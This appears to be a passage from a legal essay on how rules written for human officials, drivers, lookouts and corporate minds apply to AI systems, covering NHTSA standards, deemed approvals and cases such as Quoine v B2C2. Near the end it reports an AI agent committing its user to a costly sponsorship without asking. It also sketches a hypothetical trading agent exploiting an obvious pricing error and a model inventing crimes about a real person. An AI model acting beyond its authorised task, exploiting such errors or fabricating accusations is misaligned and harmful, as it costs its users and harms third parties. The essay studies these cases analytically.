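Germany also has an older legal fiction for cases where nobody makes a decision. Under a deemed approval (*Genehmigungsfiktion*), the law treats a permit as granted if the authority fails to respond to a complete application in time. The rule is meant to protect applicants from slow officials. In the same bill on administrative procedure, the federal government plans to make deemed approval the rule instead of the exception.

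The fiction of approval has not worked everywhere. In February and March 2026, officials asked the German states about a version for "repowering", the replacement of old wind turbines and similar plants with newer ones. The responses were entirely negative. The Bundesregierung reports that the fiction caused legal uncertainty and extra work, failed to speed up approvals, and in some cases made it harder for applicants to plan. It decided not to extend that version to other kinds of plant. The report doesn't explain the failure in detail, but one likely reason is that a permit granted without examination is a weak basis for an expensive project.

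The government is more selective about trade licences. It wants deemed approval for pawnbrokers and insurance brokers but not for security firms, because an official should first establish that the people who run security firms are reliable. A machine's decision differs from an official's silence, since the machine may have examined something about the case. But in both situations, if people depend on an approval because someone has judged the case, deeming it approved does not provide that judgement.

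### Can a language model weigh reasons?

The German rule makes sense for software that applies fixed criteria, but a language model can do more. Pintarich's accountant sent the tax office submissions of six and eight pages. A current model could read both, compare them with section 8AAG and write a balanced answer in about a minute. It would probably notice an unusual excuse that was on no list. If discretion only means responding to reasons, lawmakers may have excluded software that can exercise it.

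The legal benchmarks and law school grades discussed earlier don't settle this, because they mostly measure whether a model can find and apply the law. Section 8AAG allows several answers, so a model could know the law perfectly and still use the power badly. Giving a model real applications and changing them in controlled ways would provide better evidence.

The simplest experiment is to submit the same file many times. If the answer changes, chance is deciding some of the cases. Researchers could then change details that should not matter, such as the taxpayer's name, the order of the paragraphs or the quality of the prose. They would also have to change something that should matter, such as by adding a hospital record that explains the delay, because a program that refuses everyone is perfectly consistent but completely fetters its discretion. In a good result, the answer would change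 often for relevant reasons and rarely for irrelevant ones. Human officials should take the same test for comparison.

When one model replaces many officials, its consistency can also make mistakes harder to expose. Suppose 100 officials each receive one application of an unusual kind, and each has a one-in-ten chance of misjudging it. About ten applicants will lose unfairly, and they can point to the roughly ninety others who won. If one model handles all 100 applications and has a one-in-ten chance of misjudging this kind of case, the average number of mistakes is the same, but usually nobody loses and occasionally all 100 do. When they all lose, there is no successful applicant whose treatment could expose the mistake. Once someone finds it, though, a single correction can fix all 100 cases.

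A model's written reasons need a separate check, because a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the result. If a model's explanation for refusing an application is that the taxpayer ignored two reminders, researchers can remove the reminders from the file and run the model again. If it still refuses, the reminders were not decisive, and the explanation was at best incomplete. Humans also give reasons they thought of afterwards, but an official can be questioned under oath and the answers compared with notes made at the time, as Celantano's were. For a model, the agency would need to keep the exact version and the full file so that a court could repeat the experiment.

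A decision-maker should also be open to correction. If the taxpayer shows that the office confused two payment dates, any answer that depended on those dates should change, but it should not change merely because the taxpayer repeats the same complaint more angrily. Researchers can measure how a model responds in both cases. A model that gives way to persistence would favour people who have the time or confidence to keep writing, or an AI agent to write for them.

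Good results on all of these tests would weaken the case for banning automation of every discretionary decision. They would be most persuasive for small decisions in the applicant's favour, such as waiving a late fee, where a mistake costs the state little money and an official can still review every refusal. They would not justify a general permission like Bavaria's, because a model that handles late fees well may handle building permits badly. An authority would also still have to answer to the citizen for each decision, either by defending the model's reasons or by changing the result.

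### Renewing a prescription

Professional judgement raises similar problems outside government. In the United States, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (a bill on AI prescribing) and a Utah pilot for renewing prescriptions both concern a choice the law has normally left to trained people. A doctor treating high blood pressure can usually choose among several suitable drugs, and must base the choice on the particular patient.

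Renewing a prescription looks more like applying a fixed test. The drug, dose and patient are the same, and software can check that the last prescription has run out, that the dose is within the usual range and that no newly prescribed drug conflicts with the renewed one. Much of the work is like this, and a patient who runs out of tablets while waiting for an appointment may be worse off than if software had renewed the prescription promptly.

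But a renewal is also a chance to check whether the treatment is still right. A man who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for six years might answer "no" when the software asks about side effects, but mention that he has stopped driving. A doctor might ask why, and learn that he feels faint when he stands up, which he had put down to age. A language model might ask too, but a program with a fixed questionnaire would not, and it would renew the tablet that could be causing the faintness.

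One sensible arrangement is to let software approve renewals that meet a strict list of conditions and send everything else to a clinician. This makes automatic approval fairly safe in tax cases, because the taxpayer only gains from it, but in medicine an approval can also do harm. Clinicians would therefore have to check a sample of the approvals as well as every case the software referred to them, and patients would need to know whom to contact when something changed.

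A statute that simply deemed an AI system to be a prescriber would leave much of this unsettled, as did the clause that made an agent the operator of a crane. Suppose a pharmacist doubts a dose and calls the prescriber. The call protects the patient only if whoever answers can explain the choice, consider what the pharmacist has noticed and change the prescription. The AI system may be able to do all three, but calling it a prescriber does not ensure that it can. A legislature would do better to require a service that answers such questions within a set time, and to name a clinician or company that must provide it.

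### Crossing the solid line

Other rules grant no discretion but still depend on people who know when to depart from them. For example, drivers may not cross a solid line down the middle of a two-lane road. But if a broken-down van blocks one lane and the road ahead is straight and empty, a human driver slows down, looks, crosses the line to pass the van and returns to the lane. A police officer who saw this would probably do nothing.

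The driver's position differs from the tax official's because section 8AAG authorises the official to decide either way. The driver breaks the rule as written and relies on a sensible officer, prosecutor or judge to excuse the breach. The drafters may never have considered broken-down vans, or they may have assumed that no driver would wait behind one for hours.

An automated driving system (ADS) that follows the wording of the rule exactly will wait behind the stationary vehicle. The line is meant to prevent head-on collisions, but waiting can make them more likely, because the drivers behind now have to pass two stationary vehicles instead of one. If the waiting car and the gap in front of it take up ten metres, a driver passing at five metres per second spends two more seconds on the wrong side of the road. Waiting would be worse still if an ambulance were in the queue.

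Engineers could instead train the ADS on recordings of human drivers. It would learn to cross the line, but not necessarily when crossing is justified. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 crossings, of which 900 are careful manoeuvres around an obstacle and 100 are impatient overtaking near a bend. A system trained only to imitate will learn from both. It may learn to tell the situations apart, because the obstacle and the bend are visible in the data, but nothing in its training marks the first group of crossings as justified and the second as unjustified.

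Copying also changes the effect of breaking the rule. A town can tolerate impatient drivers because they are few and the police can stop them. If a software update gives 10,000 vehicles the same habit, that habit becomes the way traffic moves on that road, and other drivers will adapt to it. The people who wrote the rule and the officers who enforced it leniently had allowed for occasional exceptions by people who could explain themselves.

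Lawmakers can write the exception into the rule, for example by letting any vehicle cross a solid line to pass a stationary obstacle if the driver or the ADS can see far enough ahead to return before meeting oncoming traffic. This directly serves the purpose of the line and gives engineers something to test. It works less well in situations nobody predicted, such as a police officer waving traffic across the line around a fallen tree while a cyclist comes the other way. A more open standard, such as the reasonable compliance with traffic rules required by the model law described later, covers such cases but again requires judgement.

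The vehicle could also ask a human supervisor for permission, provided the supervisor can see the road well enough and has enough time to decide. If supervisors approve every request within a second, their permission is little more than a formality. Whichever method lawmakers choose, the company should record each time the vehicle crosses the line and the conditions that led to it. An inspector can then check whether the crossings fit the line's purpose, and have the company change the software if it has begun to treat an ordinary queue as an obstacle.

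## Rules that need a body and senses

Software can try to judge when a car should cross a solid line, but other rules require something an AI agent does not have, such as a foot, eyes or a place to stand. American judges faced this problem long before computers, because companies have no bodies either.

### Where a company is

In *Pennoyer v. Neff* (1878), the US Supreme Court held that a state court could not order a nonresident to pay a personal debt unless that person consented or was served with the court papers inside the state. The rule was crude but useful for human defendants, because a person who was handed the papers in the state knew about the case and was within reach of the state's sheriff.

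Because a company has no body, judges kept the rule by treating a company as "present" in any state where it did business. They then had to decide how much business was enough. Sending salesmen to collect orders generally was not, but doing a little more than that might be.

The International Shoe Company of St Louis had no office in Washington State, but between 1937 and 1940 it employed eleven to thirteen salesmen there, whose commissions totaled more than $31,000 a year. They showed customers one sample shoe from each pair and sent the orders to St Louis for approval. When Washington demanded contributions to its unemployment fund, the company replied that it was not present in the state.

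The Supreme Court ruled for Washington in *International Shoe Co. v. Washington* (1945). Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that to call the company "present" was "to beg the question to be decided", because judges used the word for whatever activity they had already found sufficient. He asked instead whether the company had enough contact with the state to make a lawsuit there fair. It had sold shoes in Washington for years under the protection of the state's laws, and the debt arose from those sales, so it had to pay.

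Justice Hugo Black agreed with the result but feared that judges would use a vague idea of fairness to take power away from the states. The test is hard to predict, and American courts still argue about it. But they now argue about whether a company should have to defend itself in a distant court, rather than how many salesmen make it present there. The older rule, based on physical presence, also still applies to human beings. In *Burnham v. Superior Court* (1990), the Supreme Court let a California court hear a divorce case against a New Jersey man because he had received the papers while visiting the state.

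### Whoever or whatever is driving

In November 2015, Google raised a similar problem about a car it planned to build without a steering wheel or pedals. It left them out because it feared that passengers would overrule the software and make the ride more dangerous. Manufacturers in the United States must certify that every new vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering controls. Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, who the driver of its car would be.

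Google suggested that, depending on the provision, NHTSA could ignore the references to a driver, treat the automated driving system (ADS) as the driver, or treat whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver. In its reply of 4 February 2016, *Google -- compiled response to 12 Nov 15 interp request*, NHTSA chose the ADS. Since no passenger could drive, the agency thought it made more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". It warned that this "does not end the inquiry or determine the result". Google still had to show that the ADS met standards written for a human, and NHTSA wanted a way to check that it did.

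The brake standard was the clearest failure. Standard No. 135 requires a foot control for the main brakes, and the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) dates it to 1995. NHTSA agreed that the ADS was the driver, and it understood Google to say that the car would stop safely. But an ADS has no feet, and the agency could not interpret "foot control" to mean an electronic signal. Either NHTSA would have to amend the standard or Google would have to apply for an exemption.

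Another standard, No. 114, prohibits a car from shifting out of park until the brake is depressed. NHTSA accepted that this wording does not require a human foot, although it wanted to know more about how the ADS would apply the brake. The same software and brakes therefore fared differently under the two standards because only the other standard mentions a body part. Such drafting also affects technologies other than AI. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) discusses "vestigial" vehicle standards that specify hardware suited to the 1970s or 1980s.

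Treating the ADS as the driver sometimes did solve the problem. NHTSA had previously read Standard No. 108, on lighting, as forbidding a car to flash its hazard lights automatically, because the driver had to control them. Once the ADS counted as the driver, the standard no longer stopped it from switching them on. This did not settle when flashing them would help other road users, and NHTSA asked to discuss that with Google.

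### Mirrors for software

A rear-view mirror supplies information that software can receive in other ways, so NHTSA accepted that a manufacturer could satisfy Standard No. 111, on rear visibility, by sending the required view to the automated driving system (ADS) as sensor data. It took the same approach to Standard No. 101, which requires the driver to be able to reach the controls and see the warning lights. But NHTSA had no test for whether a light is "visible to" a computer, and it would not treat the vehicle as compliant without one.

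The existing test for rear-view images could not be used unchanged for the ADS. Testers place objects behind the vehicle, and the image must include the full width and height of some of them. The procedure refers repeatedly to the driver's seat and eyes, and NHTSA pointed out that the eye position of the ADS "does not exist". A camera on the bumper may also have a different field of view from a mirror inside the car. No. 104, on windscreen wipers, also defined a line through the centre of the driver's seat, but the ADS has no seat.

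An engineer could choose a camera and measure from its lens instead, but that would not ensure that the software recognises what the camera records. A mirror standard only has to make a child visible in the mirror, because its drafters assumed that a human driver who looks will normally recognise the child. Software can classify the child as a shadow even when the camera's image is clear.

NHTSA now plans to set requirements for how vehicles without human drivers detect the test cylinders behind them, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Testing detection is better than testing the view alone, because it covers part of what the human driver used to do. But software could detect cylinders much better than it detects toddlers, so the choice of test object would matter much more than it does for a mirror.

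### The passenger in the driver's seat

Some provisions mention the driver only to specify a location on the vehicle. Manufacturers put a placard with tyre information on the driver's side, and one crash test simulates an impact there. NHTSA let Google read "driver's side" as the left side of the vehicle, which identifies the location just as well.

Other provisions protect the driver, and treating software as the driver could do harm here. No. 208 requires a seat-belt warning for the driver's seat. Software has no belt to fasten, but a passenger may be sitting on the left without one, so NHTSA recommended a warning for every occupied seat. The ADS could receive an electronic signal that the stability control had failed, but the agency encouraged Google to warn passengers too, so that they could refuse to ride or report the fault.

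These were only recommendations, because NHTSA was interpreting the standards and could not add to them. It later changed some of the standards through full rule-making. In 2022 the Department of Transportation issued a final rule requiring vehicles without traditional manual controls to protect their occupants in a crash as well as other passenger vehicles do. That purpose was easy to preserve because the occupants have bodies whether or not a human is driving.

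### Certificates that the regulator cannot check

Google's vehicle had no steering wheel, so it also could not take the test for electronic stability control, which applies the brakes automatically to keep a car from skidding. In this test, set by No. 126, NHTSA has a machine turn the steering wheel in a precise pattern and measures how far the car rotates and moves sideways. Under the 2016 letter, the manufacturer of a car without a steering wheel could not certify it without an exemption or a change to the standard, even if its stability control was excellent.

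NHTSA (2020) withdrew that part of the letter in December 2020. It said that for decades before 2016 it had let manufacturers certify vehicles using simulations or engineering analysis if they took reasonable care, and that the letter had changed this policy without acknowledging it. A manufacturer could now certify a car without a steering wheel under No. 126 if it had good evidence that the car would stay as stable as the standard requires.

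The retreat did not help with the brake pedal. NHTSA distinguished a feature that a standard requires from one that appears only in the test procedure. Standard No. 135 requires the pedal itself, so a car without one does not comply, however well it stops. If the pedal had appeared only in the test procedure, the manufacturer could have shown in some other way that the car stopped in time.

This distinction works well for stability control, where the standard sets measurable limits. It works less well for warning lights and mirrors. Nobody has defined what it means for a warning to be visible to software, so a manufacturer can prepare its evidence carefully and still not know what it has to prove. The change also removed part of the regulator's independent check. NHTSA said it would use other means, instead of its usual test, to decide whether such a vehicle met the safety need behind the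 standard.

### Taking the driver out of the standard

In 2026 NHTSA began proposing amendments that avoid the question of who the driver is. They apply to vehicles without manually operated driving controls, meaning steering, accelerator and brake controls that an occupant can use to drive. A robotaxi with a steering wheel must still meet every existing requirement, even if software does all the driving.

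| Standard | Requirement for ordinary vehicles | Proposal for vehicles without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| No. 102 | The driver can see which gear is selected | No gear display |
| Nos. 103 and 104 | Defrosters, wipers and washers clear the windscreen | Neither standard applies |
| No. 110 | The tyre placard is on the driver's side | The placard is on the left side |
| No. 135 | A foot control works the main brakes, and the car stops within a set distance | No foot or hand control; the same stopping distance, with a different test |

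The reasoning is simplest for the gear display, which exists so that a driver does not select the wrong gear or forget which one the car is in. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) explains that the ADS already has this information and controls the shifting, so nobody needs the display. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) turns the informal answer Google received about the placard into a written rule.

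Wipers are more complicated because they keep the driver's view clear, and an ADS needs a clear view too. Its sensors can freeze over or collect mud, just as a windscreen can. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) would exempt the vehicle from the windscreen standards but warns that failing to monitor and clear the sensors "could constitute a vehicle safety defect". The manufacturer would also have to ensure that passengers can get out safely, for example by using the sensors to warn them of hazards outside.

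The two duties differ in how precisely they define what a manufacturer must do in advance. For ordinary vehicles, the same proposal would update the test of windscreen washers. Testers would spray on a mixture of 92.5 per cent tap water, 5 per cent saturated salt water and 2.5 per cent coarse dust, let it dry, and check that the wipers clear the specified areas within five cycles. The proposal contains no such test for the sensors that replace the driver's eyes. NHTSA could order a recall after finding that dirty sensors made a vehicle unsafe, but the manufacturer would have no set standard to meet before selling it. A flexible duty has advantages while sensor designs are changing quickly, because a detailed rule might require the wrong kind of wiper. Even so, sensors would have weaker protection in advance than windscreens.

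NHTSA also found that part of the 2016 difficulty was unnecessary, because the line through the driver's seat, which Google could not certify, appears in a definition that No. 104 never uses. NHTSA now proposes to delete it. But the standard's main requirements still depend on the driver's eyes, because the areas the wipers must clear are set by angles from where those eyes should be.

The brake proposal most clearly separates a rule's purpose from the human body it assumes. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, vehicles without manual controls would no longer need a brake pedal but would still have to meet the same stopping-distance limits. Those limits still matter because a car that needs too much road to stop is dangerous whether a foot or a computer applies the brakes.

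A pedal could also let a passenger who sees a child run into the road brake before the ADS reacts. In 2016 NHTSA suggested that Google might reconsider whether a pedal could ever be needed. But Google's general worry about passengers overruling the software applies to a pedal too, since an anxious passenger could stop a car abruptly in fast traffic for no reason. Which risk is greater depends on how often the ADS misses something a passenger sees, and the braking test does not measure that.

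NHTSA accepts that the new standard would show only that a vehicle can stop when commanded. Giving that command at the right moment is a driving skill, which US states normally test when they license drivers, while the federal government regulates vehicles. An ADS is part of the vehicle and also does the driving, so a standard for the vehicle's brakes leaves out what a driving examiner would have checked. NHTSA wants to develop tests of driving competence, but Sidley reports that as of July 2026 it had not proposed a rule. According to the law firm Crowell (2026), NHTSA has also withdrawn its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary evaluation programme.

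In late July 2026, NHTSA still listed the changes to Nos. 102, 103, 104, 110 and 135 as proposals. It had published the brake proposal on 26 June and later gave the public another 30 days to comment (NHTSA, 2026). In *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, Carter (2026) reports a further proposal on lighting, announced on 23 October.

Until amendments take effect, manufacturers need exemptions for vehicles that do not comply. Funk (2026) reports in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that the Amazon subsidiary Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years.

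### Triangles behind a truck

Some safety rules require the driver to leave the vehicle. When a truck breaks down on an American highway, federal rules give the driver ten minutes to put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles. The regulation states the distances in paces. On an ordinary two-way road, one triangle goes four paces from the truck and two go forty paces away, one in each direction.

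An ADS cannot carry a warning triangle down the road, so the driverless-vehicle companies Waymo and Aurora asked to use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead (Federal Register, 2024). The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, refused in December 2024. The beacons also conflicted with a rule that most lights on the outside of a truck must burn steadily. In April 2026, the agency granted Aurora a limited waiver of both the triangle and lighting rules, subject to conditions (FMCSA, *Cover Letter to Aurora Operations Inc*, 2026). FMCSA's *Application for Exemption From Aurora Operations, Inc* (2026) invited comments on a longer, five-year exemption.

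The triangles are meant to warn approaching drivers in time. A beacon on the truck can start flashing as soon as the truck stops, and nobody has to walk beside fast traffic, but it cannot be placed away from the truck. On a straight road this may not matter, since a bright light is visible from far beyond forty paces. It could matter a great deal near the top of a hill, where the regulation requires the driver to put a triangle between 100 and 500 feet away, towards the hill. At 65 miles per hour, 500 feet gives an approaching driver about five extra seconds, while a beacon on the far side of the hill might stay hidden until the last moment.

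Beacons also need power. One owner of a small truck fleet, quoted by CDLLife, objected that triangles stay visible even if a truck's electrical system fails completely. A beacon with its own battery would meet much of that objection. The position of the warning is harder to fix. A company could plan routes that avoid stopping near hills, but it can't choose where a truck breaks down. The waiver is therefore easier to justify on flat, open roads than for trucks everywhere.

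### A look-out by sight and hearing

Rule 5 of the 1972 international regulations on collisions at sea requires every vessel to keep a look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Crews already use radar as one of those means, but the words "as well as" make it an addition to human sight and hearing.

Rule 5 states its purpose, which is to make a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision, so a court has more room to interpret it than NHTSA had with "foot control". Cameras and microphones could satisfy the rule if they, together with the people or software using them, support an appraisal as good as a competent sailor's. A strict reader could still argue that these devices do not see or hear, so a ship with nobody looking or listening always breaks the rule.

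Sight and hearing can detect things that other instruments miss. A small wooden boat may reflect radar poorly, and in fog its horn may be the first sign of it. An autonomous ship therefore needs tests with small boats, fog signals and background engine noise, as well as with large steel ships that show up clearly on radar. Automation also has advantages, since infrared cameras work at night and computers avoid the lapses that boredom causes in human lookouts on a quiet watch.

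Owners can also put the look-out on shore, where a person watches the ship's cameras and listens to its microphones. This restores human judgement but makes the duty depend on a communications link. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 300 metres in 40 seconds, so a short loss of signal could matter in a crowded channel. The ship needs a safe way to continue or stop until the signal returns.

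The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. Under the timetable it set in 2025, a voluntary code was due for adoption in May 2026 and a binding one would take effect in January 2032. An IMO working group agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who might not need to be on board. This gives the authorities a person to hold responsible for the look-out, but a master in an office depends entirely on the ship's sensors.

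### See and avoid

American aviation rules require each person operating an aircraft to stay vigilant, when the weather permits, so as to "see and avoid" other aircraft. A drone has no pilot on board to do this, so the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2016 rules for small commercial drones rely on human sight from the ground. The remote pilot must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, without binoculars or any other aid except glasses or contact lenses, even if an observer is helping to watch it. The drone must give way to all other aircraft.

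Drone rules don't require anyone to pretend that a drone can see, but they limit it to a short range. A company that wants to inspect twenty miles of pipeline in a single flight must first get a waiver.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Drones would detect other aircraft mainly by receiving the position signals that many of them broadcast, and would give way to those aircraft. This may prevent collisions better than eyesight does, because an aircraft on a collision course can appear almost motionless in a pilot's window and be easy to miss, whereas a receiver does not depend on noticing movement.

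But gliders, old aeroplanes and other light aircraft might not broadcast anything. In busy controlled airspace, the proposal would require drones to detect them anyway. Across much of the remaining low airspace, away from airports, it would give drones the right of way over them, and their pilots would have to avoid the drones. A drone with a two-metre wingspan is very hard to spot from a moving cockpit, so this part of the rule would depend on pilots seeing something they often can't.

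## Rules that need knowledge or intention

Many rules depend on what someone knew or meant. Suppose two people leave a restaurant with other customers' umbrellas, one by mistake and the other because he wanted a free one. A camera over the door would record the same act twice, but only the second person is a thief. Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires *mens rea*, or "guilty mind".

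Courts also grade blame partly by state of mind. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), a template for state criminal laws, distinguishes between acting on purpose, knowing what will happen, consciously ignoring a serious risk (recklessness) and failing to notice a risk one should have noticed (negligence). A driver who kills a pedestrian may have committed murder, a lesser crime or no crime, depending on which state of mind prosecutors can prove.

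Rules that depend on a person's state of mind also leave people room to do useful things that sometimes turn out badly. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) gives the example of speech. A public figure who sues an American newspaper for defamation must prove that it knew its story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Some false stories go unpunished as a result, but reporters need not fear ruin over every honest mistake.

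Philosophers dispute whether an AI agent could have the kind of mind that rules about knowledge or intention require. Judges have had to apply these rules to companies, which have no minds apart from those of the people in them.

### Washing powder at the wrong price

In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords had to decide whose mind counted as Tesco's. Tesco had advertised washing powder at 2s 11d, a shilling off the usual price. When a shop in Northwich ran out of the reduced packets, an assistant put out ordinary ones, and the shop manager did not notice. A customer had to pay 3s 11d, and an inspector prosecuted Tesco for misleading the customer about the price. The Trade Descriptions Act gave traders a defence if they had taken all reasonable precautions and the offence was the fault of "another person". Tesco argued that its own shop manager was "another person".

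The Lords agreed. Lord Reid reasoned that a company's mind is the mind of the people who direct it, such as the board and the senior officers who act with its full authority. The manager of one shop among hundreds took orders from them, so his carelessness was not the company's. The result fit the purpose of the Act's defence, which was to protect traders who had set up a careful system and could not check every shelf.

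The same test worked badly for serious crimes. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. The trial judge stopped the manslaughter case against the operating company in 1990 because prosecutors could not show that anyone senior enough to represent the company was personally guilty. In 1994, however, a jury convicted OLL Ltd, a small activity company, after four teenagers died on a canoe trip in Lyme Bay. Its managing director ran the business himself, so his guilt could be treated as the company's.

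Large firms are harder to convict because their directors are further from the work. A firm that replaced its shop managers with AI agents would have even fewer people near the work whose state of mind could count.

### Adding up what employees know

An American court took the opposite approach in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, one customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank reported none of these withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, so if one employee knew the reporting rule and another knew about the cheques, the bank knew both.

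The appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that companies divide their work into small pieces and should not be able to escape a duty because no single employee knows all the relevant facts. This was sensible for a reporting rule, since a bank is better placed than anyone else to bring those facts together.

Intention is harder to combine across employees than knowledge. Ten employees who each act innocently do not together have a guilty plan. The offence also required the bank to have broken the rule wilfully, and the court looked for separate evidence of that, including the bank's indifference to its reporting duties. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to let the government prove a company's knowing fraud by combining what different employees knew.

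Adding up a company's knowledge is even stranger when software keeps the records. A company running thousands of AI agents may store millions of lines of text about what they have found and done. If all of that text counted as its knowledge, the company would "know" a vast number of things no employee had read. But if only what employees had read counted, a company could protect itself by not looking. The doctrine of wilful blindness is a partial answer, because it treats people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out.

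### Whose knowledge the rule needs

In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), the judges began with the rule instead of the company. Meridian's chief investment officer and a colleague had bought a large stake in a listed New Zealand company in Meridian's name, without telling the board. New Zealand law required anyone who acquired such a stake to disclose it as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, that they held it. Meridian argued that it had not known.

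The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, ruled against Meridian. Lord Hoffmann asked whose knowledge this particular rule was meant to count. The rule existed so that investors would quickly learn who was buying up a company. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could stay silent if its board paid little attention, so the knowledge of the people with authority to buy the shares had to count as Meridian's. He explained *Tesco* the same way, since treating a shop manager's carelessness as the company's would have defeated a defence written for careful traders.

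This approach is the most useful of the three for AI agents, because it lets a judge give different answers under different rules. Suppose a fund's AI agent buys 6 per cent of a company and records the purchase, but no employee reads the record for a month. Investors need the information as much as they did in *Meridian*, so there is a good case for treating the fund as knowing what its agent recorded. That would not mean the fund had the knowledge required for a serious crime. The drawback is that companies may not find out whose knowledge counts until a court decides.

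The UK Parliament has since chosen a more predictable test. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of certain economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, if a senior manager commits them while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it, or in deciding how to run it. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, extends the test to criminal offences generally.

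The new test makes large companies easier to convict because it also covers senior managers below board level. But it still requires a guilty individual. If an AI agent ran a substantial part of a business and no senior manager knew what it was doing, the agent would be doing a senior manager's job but would not count as a senior manager under the Act.

### Ten bitcoins for one ether

A court may also refuse to enforce a contract if one party knew the other had made a mistake about its terms. For example, a shop might not have to sell a £1,000 watch for £10 if the buyer knew that someone had mistyped the price. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide how that rule applied to two computer programs.

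B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program written by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. In April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine's staff, the exchange's own trading program stopped receiving outside prices, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. Quoine's system then began automatically buying ether at the best price on offer to close the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money.

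The only offers left were B2C2's. Boonen had programmed a default price of 10 bitcoins per ether for when there were too few other offers to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoins, when it would have received about 12 at the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The judges held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same response, so his choices had fixed in advance how B2C2's would behave. The majority asked whether, when he wrote the program or at any time before the trades, he had known that only someone making a mistake would accept that price, and had meant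 to take advantage of such a mistake. The court found that he had set the price to protect B2C2 if market data ran short, and had not foreseen what happened. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, rather than about a term of the trades.

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that B2C2 should not be allowed to keep the gain just because computers had acted before anyone could check the trades.

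Lord Mance's approach better serves the purpose of the rule, which is to stop people exploiting mistakes they can see. A human trader offered 250 times the market price would have noticed the mistake. By using a program, B2C2 removed the knowledge that might have undone the deal. Ayres and Balkin argue that in general nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent, and the same objection applies here. The majority still had a point, since traders need to know that a completed trade will stand, and Quoine's own system had failed.

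### When nobody chose the price

The majority's approach depended on there being a programmer who chose the price. Suppose a company instead tells an AI agent to trade ether profitably. The agent notices that most offers have disappeared, works out that some buyers must accept any price, and asks for 10 bitcoins. Nobody at the company chose that figure or the strategy, and the people who trained the model may never have considered cryptocurrency trading. A judge looking for a programmer who knew about the mistake would find nobody, even though the agent exploited it far more directly than Boonen's program had.

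A judge could ask what the person who deployed the agent knew about how it usually behaved. If the agent had exploited obvious errors ten times before and the company had kept it running, the company would struggle to claim it didn't know. For the first such trade, though, Lord Mance's test would work much better. It depends on what a reasonable trader would have realised, so it doesn't matter who devised the strategy or whether anyone did. A judge might also follow *Meridian* and count the agent's own information as the company's knowledge, because the company had given it authority to trade.

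In a 2026 dispute, an AI agent departed far from what its user intended. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

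Yao would have courts examine the record of instructions, plans and actions to find where the agent went beyond the task its user had authorised. In this case, that would be when the agent committed Heyneman to a major payment without asking him. Yao accepts that a broad instruction can be read as either allowing or excluding sponsorship, since sponsorship is one way to get into a conference. The record is still more helpful than asking what Heyneman intended about sponsorship, because he had probably not thought about it.

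### Doing without the agent's mind

Ayres and Balkin would use objective standards, which judge conduct by what a reasonable person would have done or foreseen, instead of searching for an AI's state of mind. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Where the law already demands more than reasonableness, as it does from a trustee, those people would have to meet the higher standard.

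One of their examples is a language model that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the model knew the list was false, so they would treat the model like a defective product. Its designers would be liable if they had not taken reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output. A person who asked for the list and published it would still be subject to the ordinary rules of defamation, because that person has intentions.

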